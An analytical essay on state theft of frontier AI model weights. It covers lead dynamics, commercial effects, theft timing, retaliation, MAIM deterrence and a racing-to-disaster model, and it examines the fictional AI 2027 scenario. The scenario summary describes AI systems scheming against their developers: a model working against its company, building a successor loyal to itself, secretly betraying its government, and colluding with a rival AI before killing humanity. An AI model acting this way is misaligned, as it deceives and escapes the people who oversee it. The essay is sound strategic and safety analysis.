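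The result is very different if, as Banerjee assumes, the thief gets the same multiplier as the leader. If both work five times as fast once they have the model, the thief is five months of unaided research behind when its copy starts running, and the gap stays that size. A rival that had stolen nothing would be 55 months behind after a year. The lasting parity that The Cipher Brief describes would need something close to this assumption, or a series of thefts. In either example, a large multiplier makes theft valuable mainly because a rival without the model would fall so far behind.

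### Competing with a stolen copy

A company whose model is stolen still has the model and can keep selling it. Banerjee doubts that a thief could profit from selling it too, because the company has an advantage in chips and costs. He allows for one exception, where the stolen model is unreleased and offers better value than anything on sale. He assumes the company would then release its own best model and still outcompete the thief.

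Theft may force the leading developer to lower its prices. The developer has to charge enough to pay for training its next model, whereas a thief has no training costs to recover and could charge little more than the cost of running its copy. The developer could match that price only by giving up the profit that funds its research. But serving more customers takes more chips, so a shortage of chips would probably limit a Chinese service running a stolen model to a small part of the market. Many large customers would also not want to be caught using it. The developer would be worse off if the thief published the weights, because anyone with enough chips could then offer the model.

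American developers already face cheaper competitors. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) carries a Bloomberg Businessweek article in which reporters had seven models build the same website for an imaginary coffee shop. Most of the sites worked fully. The attempt cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. OpenAI's budget model cost $4.35, so low prices are not unique to Chinese companies.

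Polsia, a San Francisco start-up in the article, cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a MiniMax model. Its founder said he would use Anthropic if cost were not a problem. Customers pay Anthropic more because its models are better, and a theft would threaten that advantage.

So far the advantage has held up well. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that lifted Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. Yet China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours. Many customers evidently still pay for the best model, or for a supplier they trust, even when a cheaper model could do much of the work.

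The Cipher Brief describes a more serious threat, that Chinese developers could use a stolen model to train smaller ones and sell comparable capabilities at much lower prices. Smaller models need less computing power to run, which would partly make up for the developers' shortage of chips, and it would be harder to prove where the models' abilities came from.

Smaller models trained on the stolen model's answers would not match the original. Epoch AI cites experiments in which DeepSeek trained smaller models on the answers of its R1 model. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5 per cent, a model with 32 billion weights scored 62.1, and one with 7 billion scored 49.1. The gap was much narrower in mathematics, where R1 scored 97.3 per cent and the model with 7 billion weights scored 92.8. A robbed company would therefore lose most in narrow, repetitive work, where customers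 care about price and a small model is good enough, and least among customers who need the best model available.

### Domestic rivals and the cost of a response

Theft from the leading company does not reduce its lead over other American companies, but it may let China overtake those companies. According to Tom's Hardware, models from nearly all the other leading Western developers scored between Claude Fable 5.2 and the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index in November. By that measure, a state that stole Fable 5.2 would have had a better model than any OpenAI, Google or Meta had released. Even if those companies had protected their own weights perfectly, they might still have had to compete with cheaper models trained using Anthropic's stolen weights.

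The other companies would also gain something, because some customers might leave the victim for them and a thief who had studied the victim's model would know little about theirs. They would gain most if the victim had to stop work.

An emergency response could easily slow the victim down. The company would have to find out how the thief got in, replace any machines it no longer trusted, and take access to the weights away from people who use them every day. If its research stopped for a month, a domestic rival three months behind would be only two months behind when the research resumed.

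Permanent restrictions could set the leader back more. Suppose the new security slows the leader to 80 per cent of its old pace, while the thief continues at 60 per cent of that pace. In the main example, the two-month gap would grow by only 0.2 months each month, and the leader would need 25 months instead of 12.5 to restore its seven-month lead. The restrictions could still be worthwhile, because a second theft would undo whatever the leader had regained.

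Gekker and colleagues call for public investment in protections that companies cannot justify commercially, because much of the benefit of security against theft goes to the public. A developer whose weights were stolen would have a further reason to want new rules to apply to everyone, since its rivals could otherwise continue without slowing down.

The effect on trust is harder to estimate, because no frontier developer is publicly known to have suffered such a theft. Customers might reasonably suspect that an intruder who reached the company's best-protected file also accessed other data, even though the weights themselves contain no record of what customers have typed into the service.

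Investors would have to decide how much of the company's value was in the stolen model. El Financiero reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have been seeking valuations of about a trillion dollars in their stock-market debuts. Much of that value must depend on models they have yet to build, which a thief of today's weights would not have. Investors may not make this distinction at first. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its value in one day in January 2025 after DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones, although nobody had stolen anything from Nvidia.

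The government is also a customer, and officials might react more strongly to a theft than the measured loss would justify. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, and none had a clear answer. Qian argues that perceived threats matter more than benchmarks in this debate. Officials might therefore conclude that a company had lost the race after the theft of a single model.

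### Whether to release or hold back

If the stolen model was unreleased, the company would have good reasons to release it soon. It could earn money from the model before it became outdated and give network defenders the same tool the attackers had. AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. A theft could cut that time from several months to the few weeks the thief needs to set up its copy.

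But a general release would also give the model to criminals and to governments other than the thief, and it would let companies without the stolen copy distil it. When the danger is mainly in cyber operations, giving selected defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos, seems better. That would bring in less money than a general release, and it would help only if the company knew about the theft.

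The company might prefer to delay releasing its next models, because rivals cannot distil a model they cannot access. ChinaTalk argues that the United States could keep its lead despite longer delays. If copying saves Chinese developers about six months, and American companies hold each model back for six months longer, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from. China might then remain about as far behind the best released models, while American companies' internal models moved further ahead.

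Delaying releases works against distillers, but it also makes the models more valuable to steal. If China remained seven months behind released models, and American companies held their models back for eight months instead of two, their true lead would be 15 months instead of nine. A thief who took the newest internal model and had it running in a month would then gain 14 months instead of eight. Longer delays are therefore a sound way to protect a lead only if a company can keep its weights safe, and a company that has just lost a model has reason to doubt that it can.

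The leading developer would also be under more pressure to sell its models quickly. It loses revenue with each month of delay, while facing higher security bills and nervous investors. Even if it wanted to delay for safety testing, it would have less time to do so. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. In the main example, that lead has shrunk from seven months to two.

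## When to steal, and the theft imagined in AI 2027

A state that could steal a model today may do better to wait. Next year's model will probably be more useful, especially if it speeds up AI research, but by then the developer may have made it harder to steal. Stealing now also risks discovery, and a company that knows one model has been stolen will guard the next one more closely.

### One attempt or several

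Suppose, using invented numbers, that a theft now would succeed with probability 0.6 and bring the thief three months closer to the leader. A theft next year would succeed with probability 0.3 and bring it eight months closer. If the thief can try only once, stealing now gains it 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 months on average, and waiting gains it 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. Waiting is better unless the later theft's probability of success falls below 1.8 / 8 = 0.225.

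These averages leave out the thief's attitude to risk. If it waits, it has a 70 per cent chance of ending up with nothing, against 40 per cent if it steals now. It also has to guess how good the developer's security will be next year. If it expects its chance of success to fall to 20 per cent by then, it would do better to steal now, so a developer that announces a security upgrade long before installing it may prompt an earlier theft. The upgrade would still help the developer, which would lose 1.8 months on average instead of 2.4.

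The choice changes if the thief can try twice. If trying now would not affect the later attempt, the thief should do both, for an average gain of 4.2 months. If the first attempt alerts the developer and cuts the later attempt's chance of success to *q*, the average gain from both is 1.8 + 8*q* months. That is still better than only waiting if *q* is above 0.075, a quarter of the original chance.

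The best time to steal therefore depends heavily on the chance of detection. Suppose that discovery would make a second theft impossible, and that the developer discovers the first attempt with probability *d*. Then *q* = 0.3(1 − *d*), and the thief should steal now, and again later if it goes unnoticed, as long as *d* is below 75 per cent. Above that, it should save its attempt for a better model. The second theft may also be worth less to a thief that already has a good model. If it is worth five months after a successful first theft, the limit for *d* falls to about 68 per cent.

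### China's choice in the scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) imagines China deciding when to steal a leading American company's model weights. The scenario came out in April 2025, so everything in it after that date is fiction. It calls the American company OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent.

In the AI 2027 scenario, China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models. China's leader begins to merge the country's AI research into a single project under DeepCent. More than 80 per cent of new chips go to a site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

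Chinese spies have been taking OpenBrain's research secrets for years, but the weights are harder to steal. China's hackers think they could steal them with the spies' help, though perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. China's leaders can take the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one that they may no longer be able to steal.

Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's research on algorithms 50 per cent faster. China waits, and by January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which makes the same research three times as fast. OpenBrain's security is still only at SL3, the level meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders. In terms of the invented example, the later theft is much more valuable and hardly any more difficult.

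### The theft of February 2027

OpenBrain does not release Agent-2. About 200 of its employees and 50 government officials know what the model can do, and several of the employees are spies. In February the company presents the model to the National Security Council, the Department of Defense and the government's AI testing institute. Officials are most interested in its hacking ability. Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once.

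Someone in the administration suggests nationalising OpenBrain, but other cabinet officials call that premature. A staffer gives the President a memo with options ranging from business as usual to full nationalisation. His advisers from the technology industry say nationalisation would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". The President settles for adding security requirements to the company's defence contract.

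In AI 2027, China steals Agent-2 before these requirements can make a difference. An AI system that monitors OpenBrain's network detects an unusual transfer. The company informs the White House, and the signs clearly point to a state. Russia also tries to steal the model, but fails because it started late and had not infiltrated the right places.

The White House puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team, with orders to prevent another theft. OpenBrain closes most of its data centres' outside connections. It has to keep fast links between the sites that train models together, so it adds monitoring and encryption to those.

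The President also authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent. The attacks do no serious immediate damage, because China already has 40 per cent of its AI compute at Tianwan, cut off from outside networks. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

After the theft, the government tightens security at OpenBrain rather than nationalising it straight away. In May it requires security clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models, and some foreigners and people sympathetic to AI safety lose their jobs or are moved aside. By August it is wiretapping employees, which exposes the last Chinese spy. It also plans how it might use the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over private industry, to hand other companies' data centres to OpenBrain.

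In AI 2027, a joint committee of officials and executives takes charge of oversight in October, after a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, may be working against the company. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute this step to fears about the model, the company's power and the loss of jobs. The theft brings the government into the company's security team but not its management.

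### Two months behind

The table follows the two companies through the scenario. Its research multiplier covers only work on algorithms, which the scenario treats as about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more compute.

| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's best model in use | Its research multiplier | DeepCent's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early to mid-2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | About six months behind |
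| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Preparing the theft |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Getting the stolen Agent-2 to run efficiently |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 | Two months behind, with a multiplier of 10 |
| November 2027, race ending | Agent-5 | Not given | Three months behind |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | Safer-1 | About 20 | Level |
| February 2028, slowdown ending | Safer-3 | 200 | Close behind, with a multiplier of 150 |

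In August DeepCent is progressing at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute. If it had been one month behind in March and progressed at that pace, it would be about three and a half months behind by August, so theft of the weights alone does not easily explain a gap of only two months. In the story a spy also passes on the design of Agent-3, which presumably accounts for some of the difference.

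A two-month lag could also take DeepCent more than two months to make up, because OpenBrain's research is speeding up. OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 10 in June to 25 in August, so in those two months it does between 20 and 50 months' worth of ordinary algorithmic research. DeepCent, with a multiplier of 10, would need two to five months to do the same work.

### Both endings

The story divides in October 2027, when the committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. The safety researchers want to stop. Their opponents answer that the evidence against the model is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. The most important effect of the theft in the scenario seems to be that OpenBrain loses most of the time it could have spent checking whether Agent-4 was safe, even though China never takes the lead.

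In the race ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. By November China is desperate for a mutual slowdown and offers large concessions, but the President refuses because the United States is winning. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4. In 2029 the American and Chinese AI systems arrange a peace deal that serves their own goals, and in 2030 the system they jointly designed kills almost all of humanity.

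In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds Safer-1, a weaker model whose reasoning people can read, and loses the rest of its lead as a result. The President then makes a deal with the heads of the other American companies, which Kokotajlo and colleagues call "soft nationalization". He uses the Defense Production Act to close the projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and sell OpenBrain most of their compute. Its share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 per cent, five times DeepCent's.

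With these chips OpenBrain slowly pulls ahead again, so compute matters more in this ending than the stolen weights. American cyberattacks, and the precautions they force on China, already slow DeepCent by about 25 per cent in December 2027 and by 40 per cent in February 2028. In July 2028 the two countries agree to replace their chips with ones that can run only a jointly designed AI system that enforces the treaty. DeepCent's model has secretly betrayed China during the negotiations, and the new order favours the United States.

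Both endings begin after the theft, so the scenario doesn't show what would have happened if China had failed to steal Agent-2. If DeepCent had still been six months behind in October, OpenBrain might have been able to carry out the same slowdown and keep a lead.

### The assumptions and the record

The theft in AI 2027 depends on four assumptions, which Dean, who also worked on the main scenario, explains in his security forecast. They are that China is about six months behind, that the leading American company reaches SL3 during 2026, that the government learns of a theft within a month, and that the company then needs about a year to get from SL3 to SL5, the level meant to stop the most capable states.

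The six-month lag was a fair estimate but probably low. Dean meant the lag behind American companies' internal models, and that lag was closer to nine months by late 2026. A longer lag would make a theft more valuable than it is in the AI 2027 story.

Dean was also nearly right about SL3, if the Financial Times' anonymous sources were right about OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026. Insiders may be the weakest point, and the fictional thieves need their help. Greenblatt objected in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* that Anthropic had exempted some insiders from its own standard only days before announcing that it was applying the standard. He added that outsiders do not know how many employees have the kind of access the exemption covers.

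The assumption about discovery can't be tested directly without a known theft. In the story, OpenBrain notices the theft the same morning, sooner than Dean's forecast requires, but in real breaches advanced intruders often go unnoticed for years. If OpenBrain had noticed nothing, the President would have had no reason to retaliate or send in military staff, and China could have come back for Agent-3.

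Moving from SL3 to SL5 in a year looks too fast. Dean assumes that the government makes it a top priority and that AI systems do much of the work, but neither was true of any developer's security by December 2026. The story requires SL5 by the end of 2027, whereas the SL5 Task Force hopes only that developers will be ready to make the change by 2028 or 2029.

Dean supports his forecast with anonymous polls of security professionals at workshops on AI security. Respondents strongly agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. They also agreed that companies would probably need government help to reach SL5, and leaned towards thinking it would take more than six months. People who attend such workshops are probably more worried about theft than most of their profession, so the polls may overstate the danger.

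China's national project had the least support in the record of any part of the AI 2027 scenario. In late 2026 Chinese developers were still competing and publishing their models separately, and even Huawei's Horinger site was small beside the largest American data centre. In the scenario, the first American cyberattacks fail because China has gathered so many chips behind strong defences. In reality the attackers might face weaker defences but would have many more sites to attack.

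The American government became involved sooner than in AI 2027, where the President is still reluctant in February 2027 to go beyond contract terms. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing in May 2026 to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful new models. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, apparently for fear that the wrong people would gain its hacking abilities. The White House did this without any known theft of weights.

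The dates depend on very fast AI progress. When *AI 2027* came out, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, but their median estimates were somewhat later, according to a note added in November 2025. An update in July 2025 had already made the median for an AI that can replace the best programmers a year and a half later. Slower progress would give developers longer to improve their security, but it would also give a state time for more than one long operation.

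### Why China steals only once

In AI 2027, China never obtains another American model after Agent-2. Agent-3 is a file of about ten terabytes, and copying it out would take more than three months because most outside connections are closed. American intelligence agencies are confident they would see preparations for a larger operation. In August, some Chinese officials suggest trying again anyway.

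When readers questioned this part of the story online after publication, one of the scenario's authors replied that a theft of Agent-3 or Agent-4 was also very plausible, and that the decision to include only one theft had been a toss-up. He recalled two main reasons for stopping at one. OpenBrain and the government could quickly and cheaply make a second theft harder and slower, and China had less to gain because it was only two or three months behind by then. He was also unsure about the assumption that the two sides' sabotage of each other would roughly cancel out.

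The security reason is the better of the two. The value of a second theft depends on how much research is done in those two or three months, and by the scenario's figures it is years' worth. A state that feared losing the race for good might accept a small chance of success and heavy losses to get Agent-4.

A reader who had commented on a draft, but had not written the scenario, reported changing his mind. He now guessed that China would have stolen at least the results of Agent-3's or Agent-4's later training, and probably the full weights as well. He had become less confident in limits on outgoing data, because developers were moving towards smaller models with more of this later training, and thieves might be able to compress what they took. He still thought a single theft possible. The author's reply shows that he, by contrast, had been uncertain from the start.

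If the reader is right, choosing when to steal is much less of a problem. OpenBrain has only three main models to steal between the start of 2027 and December, when its security becomes very strong. A thief that could steal two of them would have little reason not to steal the first.

### What a scenario can establish

A detailed scenario can show whether each step in a chain of events makes sense given the one before. It also gives dates and numbers that can be checked, which is how we can tell that AI 2027 judged American security well and expected China to centralise too soon. But so much detail makes the scenario unlikely to come true as a whole. If each of the four assumptions had an independent 70 per cent chance of being right, the chance of all four being right would be only 24 per cent.

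Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people. These sources are useful for finding reactions that a single writer would miss, but they are much weaker evidence of what a president would do after a real theft, since the players face no actual voters, courts or Chinese response.

The scenario's choice of companies also affects its outcome. *AI 2027 Response*, a critique, argues that the scenario concentrates on OpenBrain and DeepCent and overlooks how companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta could complicate nationalisation. In the story, though, the other American companies lobby for rules to slow OpenBrain and later give up their projects in return for a share of power. Kokotajlo's group concedes in a note that seizing their data centres would be a political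 and legal nightmare.

The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, has three leading American companies. China still steals Agent-2, and DeepCent prepares to release it as Deep-1. The White House sends military and intelligence staff to all three. The companies comply with the new security rules but put speed first, because each fears losing to the other two.

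## Retaliation, deterrence and the pace of the race

In *AI 2027*, the US President responds to the theft of Agent-2 with cyberattacks that do China little immediate harm. A real government could also try sanctions, chip controls or talks, but none of these would recover the stolen copy.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* describes a scenario in which an American company has built a model that makes its AI research about ten times as fast. The company doubts its safeguards and plans to stop development for at least a few months to improve them. American intelligence has seen signs that foreign states know about the model and may be planning to steal it. While people are still discussing what to do, one of those states takes the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses the model to build more powerful ones while the company's own development is stopped. The state may then lose control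 of the new models, or keep control and use them to attack other countries.

The paper sets out what the government should do in the first 48 hours if an AI system escapes control, but for stolen weights it covers only detection and prevention, on the grounds that little can be done after a theft. The government could lock down the data centre, negotiate with the suspected attacker or disrupt its hacking operations before they succeed. The paper also suggests announcing in advance that the United States would treat an attempt to steal weights as a threat to its national security.

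### What the victim can still do

A threat made before a theft is meant to prevent it. Suppose the theft is worth 100 units to the thief, which sees a 50 per cent chance that the victim will discover it, identify the culprit and retaliate. The punishment must then do more than 200 units of harm to deter the theft. After the theft, the thief already has the weights, but the victim can still punish it to discourage another attempt, or threaten further harm unless it limits how it uses the copy. Such a demand is hard to enforce, because nobody can verify that a state has deleted every copy of a file.

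Publicly naming the thief is the mildest response. According to CNAS, the White House did something similar over distillation in April 2026, in a memo that also previewed steps to hold the foreign entities accountable. Public attribution carries little risk of escalation by itself, and it helps a government win allies' support for sanctions and warn other developers. But the proof may come from spies or intercepted messages that the government wants to protect. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also expect identifying the thief to get harder, because advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods of attack.

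Sanctions would hurt companies more than intelligence services. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* proposes three stages for punishing distillers. The government would first restrict their access to American technology, then cut them off from American cloud computing and sanction the individuals responsible, and finally block the companies' assets and dealings. At each stage it would tell them what they must do to have the penalties eased. This could work against distillation, because it needs continued access and a company can visibly stop doing it. After a theft of weights, sanctions could reduce the stolen model's commercial value by making companies afraid to use it or anything trained on it, but they would hardly affect a secret military programme.

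China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, as it has done before. The United States can separate almost no heavy rare earths itself and has little buffer against a long restriction. Companies can also easily evade sanctions for a time. Just Security cites evidence that blacklisted Chinese companies have set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks.

Tighter chip controls would limit how widely the thief could use the model and slow the training of its successors. They would do little to prevent secret use, since China already has many more chips than an intelligence service would need to run a stolen model. Organisers of a strategy game about the AI race have found that interrupting chip supplies slows AI progress without stopping it, and makes the situation less stable.

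Attacks on data centres are much more dangerous. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) mentions three precedents for sabotage: Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. All three programmes depended on special equipment or materials, but a stolen model could run in almost any data centre, so the victim would do better to attack the few very large sites where the thief trains new models. This might win back some of the lost lead, but it would not remove the stolen copy.

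Even a cyberattack could lead to war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. In the strategy game described in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI. If the victim of a theft used force to restore its lead, the thief could have the same motive to attack.

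Negotiation has the lowest risk of escalation and could produce agreements that punishment cannot, such as a commitment by both states not to publish the weights or let the model do AI research without human supervision. The victim might even explain its safety methods to the thief, because an accident with the copy could harm both. But a president who negotiated with a thief would look weak at home, and the thief would learn that stealing can bring the victim to negotiate.

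Two newer exercises have tested related problems, though neither was about a state stealing a frontier model. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes a game in which criminals exploit FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer has government backing. In the second round, an equally capable open-weight model appears with few safety constraints. The government then loses the leverage it had in the first round, because controlling FlowGPT's developer no longer gives it control of the capability. The same would happen if a thief published stolen weights. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise on defending the country against AI-enabled hacking, which the American think tank ran with members of two House committees on 21 July 2026.

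### Deterrence by sabotage

Deterrence may work better if it is aimed at what a rival builds, which is easier to see than what it steals. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, proposes a version of this. A country that alone had superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might be able to dominate all the others, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. The paper argues that rival states would therefore sabotage any project that seemed close to superintelligence, and that each state, knowing this, would hold back.

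"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to attack a rival's AI project before it is finished. The state could start with spying and covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run, and escalate to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres.

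Espionage is essential to MAIM, because a state has to know how advanced its rival's AI is before it can decide whether to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues count weight theft among the covert measures. A reader's comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article calls theft "arguably a type of maiming attack", since it narrows the gap between the two states. For a lagging state, theft may even be better than sabotage, because the state gains a model, leaves no visible damage for the leader to show the world, and has less reason to bomb the leader's facilities.

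Strong security could therefore prevent theft but make war more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. They recommend that states avoid defences against sabotage that could look like a drastic escalation. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls for protecting weights from terrorists, but describes security that would stop a superpower as implausible.

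Isolated networks, vetted staff and guarded buildings protect against sabotage as well as theft. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missiles. SL5 security would make deterrence somewhat more dependent on that threat. This does not justify a developer leaving its weights exposed, because thieves can also pass them on or run them without safeguards.

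Critics mainly doubt that states could apply the threat reliably. Wildeford and Delaney say that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states could draw the line at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human researchers. They add that threats can deter without a precise limit. The United States has never said exactly how bad a cyberattack must be to bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack.

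MAIM's red line is useful only if rivals can see someone crossing it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the proposal assumes. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks AI improving itself could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years, and that states could agree to data centre inspections. They also say that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a policy of attacking first makes misreading the evidence more harmful.

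In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND researcher Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible at all, saying that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja have fewer targets in mind, since frontier training takes place in enormous data centres that are hard to hide or put underground. Both views may be right, because sabotage could plausibly delay the training of a new model, but after a theft the existing model could be running in hundreds of places.

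Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had also objected that a state loses about as much by halting its own project as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well carry on and hope that doesn't happen. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and might choose less alarming methods. This is a good argument that threats could slow a rival down, but it doesn't show that they would stop one.

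The disagreement depends largely on how suddenly AI confers power. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, with no single moment when one country could dominate. If so, a state that is a few months behind has little reason to start a war. The commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article replies that if research accelerates, a small gap in time may become a large gap in capability. The same effect made the thief's position worsen in the earlier example with research multipliers.

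Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each invests in intelligence, AI development and the resilience of its society. He would disperse and harden AI infrastructure so that no first strike could succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly proposes deterring conflict by making AI infrastructure more resilient. On this view, better security makes war less likely, whereas under MAIM too much security may make it more likely.

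A promise not to attack may be hard to keep. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. Both economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but the model's equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the possibility of a first strike makes the competition worse. The result follows from the payoffs the model assumes, so it is a warning about incentives but limited evidence of how likely sabotage is.

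### Faster or slower

A successful theft speeds up the thief at first. Its effect on the leader is less obvious, because theft changes both how much the leader gains from developing its next model and how much it loses if that model is late.

Economists call the ability to keep the profits from one's own invention appropriability. American developers spend billions on training and try to recover the money from subscriptions and other sales. According to Just Security, they can do this only if their best capabilities remain exclusive for a while, and distillation undermines that exclusivity. Theft of the weights could undermine it more thoroughly.

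A model might cost $2 billion to develop and earn $500 million a month, after running costs, for the seven months before rivals match it, or $3.5 billion in total. If a cheaper product based on a stolen copy appeared after two months and halved the developer's monthly profit, the total would fall to $2.25 billion, which barely covers the investment. If the copy cut the monthly profit to a quarter, the total would be about $1.6 billion, and the developer would have lost money by training the model.

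A company whose weights were stolen might spend more on its next model, because otherwise it would be left selling its old model against a copy. There is little evidence so far that copying discourages investment. OpenAI greatly expanded its compute in 2025, when American agencies say Chinese companies were already distilling American models. Theft of weights might discourage investment more than distillation does, especially if investors expected every new model to be stolen too.

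Testing a model, studying its behaviour and fixing its faults all take time, and a developer with a seven-month lead can spend longer on this safety work than one with a two-month lead. The theft also gives a second copy to people who may know less about the model's faults, and even a careful developer cannot make them handle it carefully.

Espionage can sometimes calm a race by correcting exaggerated fears. In 1961 American spy satellites showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than Washington had feared. A Chinese intelligence service that spied on an American company might similarly find that its secret model was less impressive than rumoured, though it might also find that the model was better than anyone had thought. Internal test results would usually be enough to show this without the weights. Stealing the weights of an unimpressive model would reassure the thief,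 but it would alarm the victim if the victim found out.

### A model of racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how a small lead could make teams careless. In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

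A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. The variable *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's capabilities, the result depends on the leader's advantage, Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ, which gives it a payoff of at most *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore has no reason to cut its precautions and overtake as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*. The leader chooses complete safety if Δ is at least *e*. Otherwise it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, and the chance of disaster is 1 − Δ/*e*.

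In the case of theft, if complete precautions would take ten months, a seven-month lead makes Δ equal to 0.7. The ten-month figure and the values for enmity are invented.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 7 months | 1 | 0.7 | 30% |
| 2 months | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 2 months | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 4 months | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

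A theft that cuts the lead from seven months to two raises the chance of disaster by 50 or 60 percentage points. Retaliation may not help, because if American sabotage won back two months but raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster would still be 60 per cent (last row).

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger grows with the number of teams, and shrinks when skill matters more than willingness to take risks. More surprisingly, they found that information about teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random from 0 to 1. If neither team knows either capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both capabilities are public, the average chance rises to 67 per cent, because teams that know they are close cut their precautions to almost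 nothing. In this example, the average is also 67 per cent if each team knows only its own capability.

In this model, an undetected theft can make disaster less likely than a detected one. If the leader still believed it was seven months ahead, with enmity at 1, it would choose a safety level of 0.7. The thief, really two months behind, could win with any level below 0.5. The leader would lose the race, but the chance of disaster would be just over 50 per cent, compared with 80 per cent if the leader had known about the theft. This assumes the thief is as good at safety as the company it robbed, which seems doubtful if it took the weights without the people who understood them.

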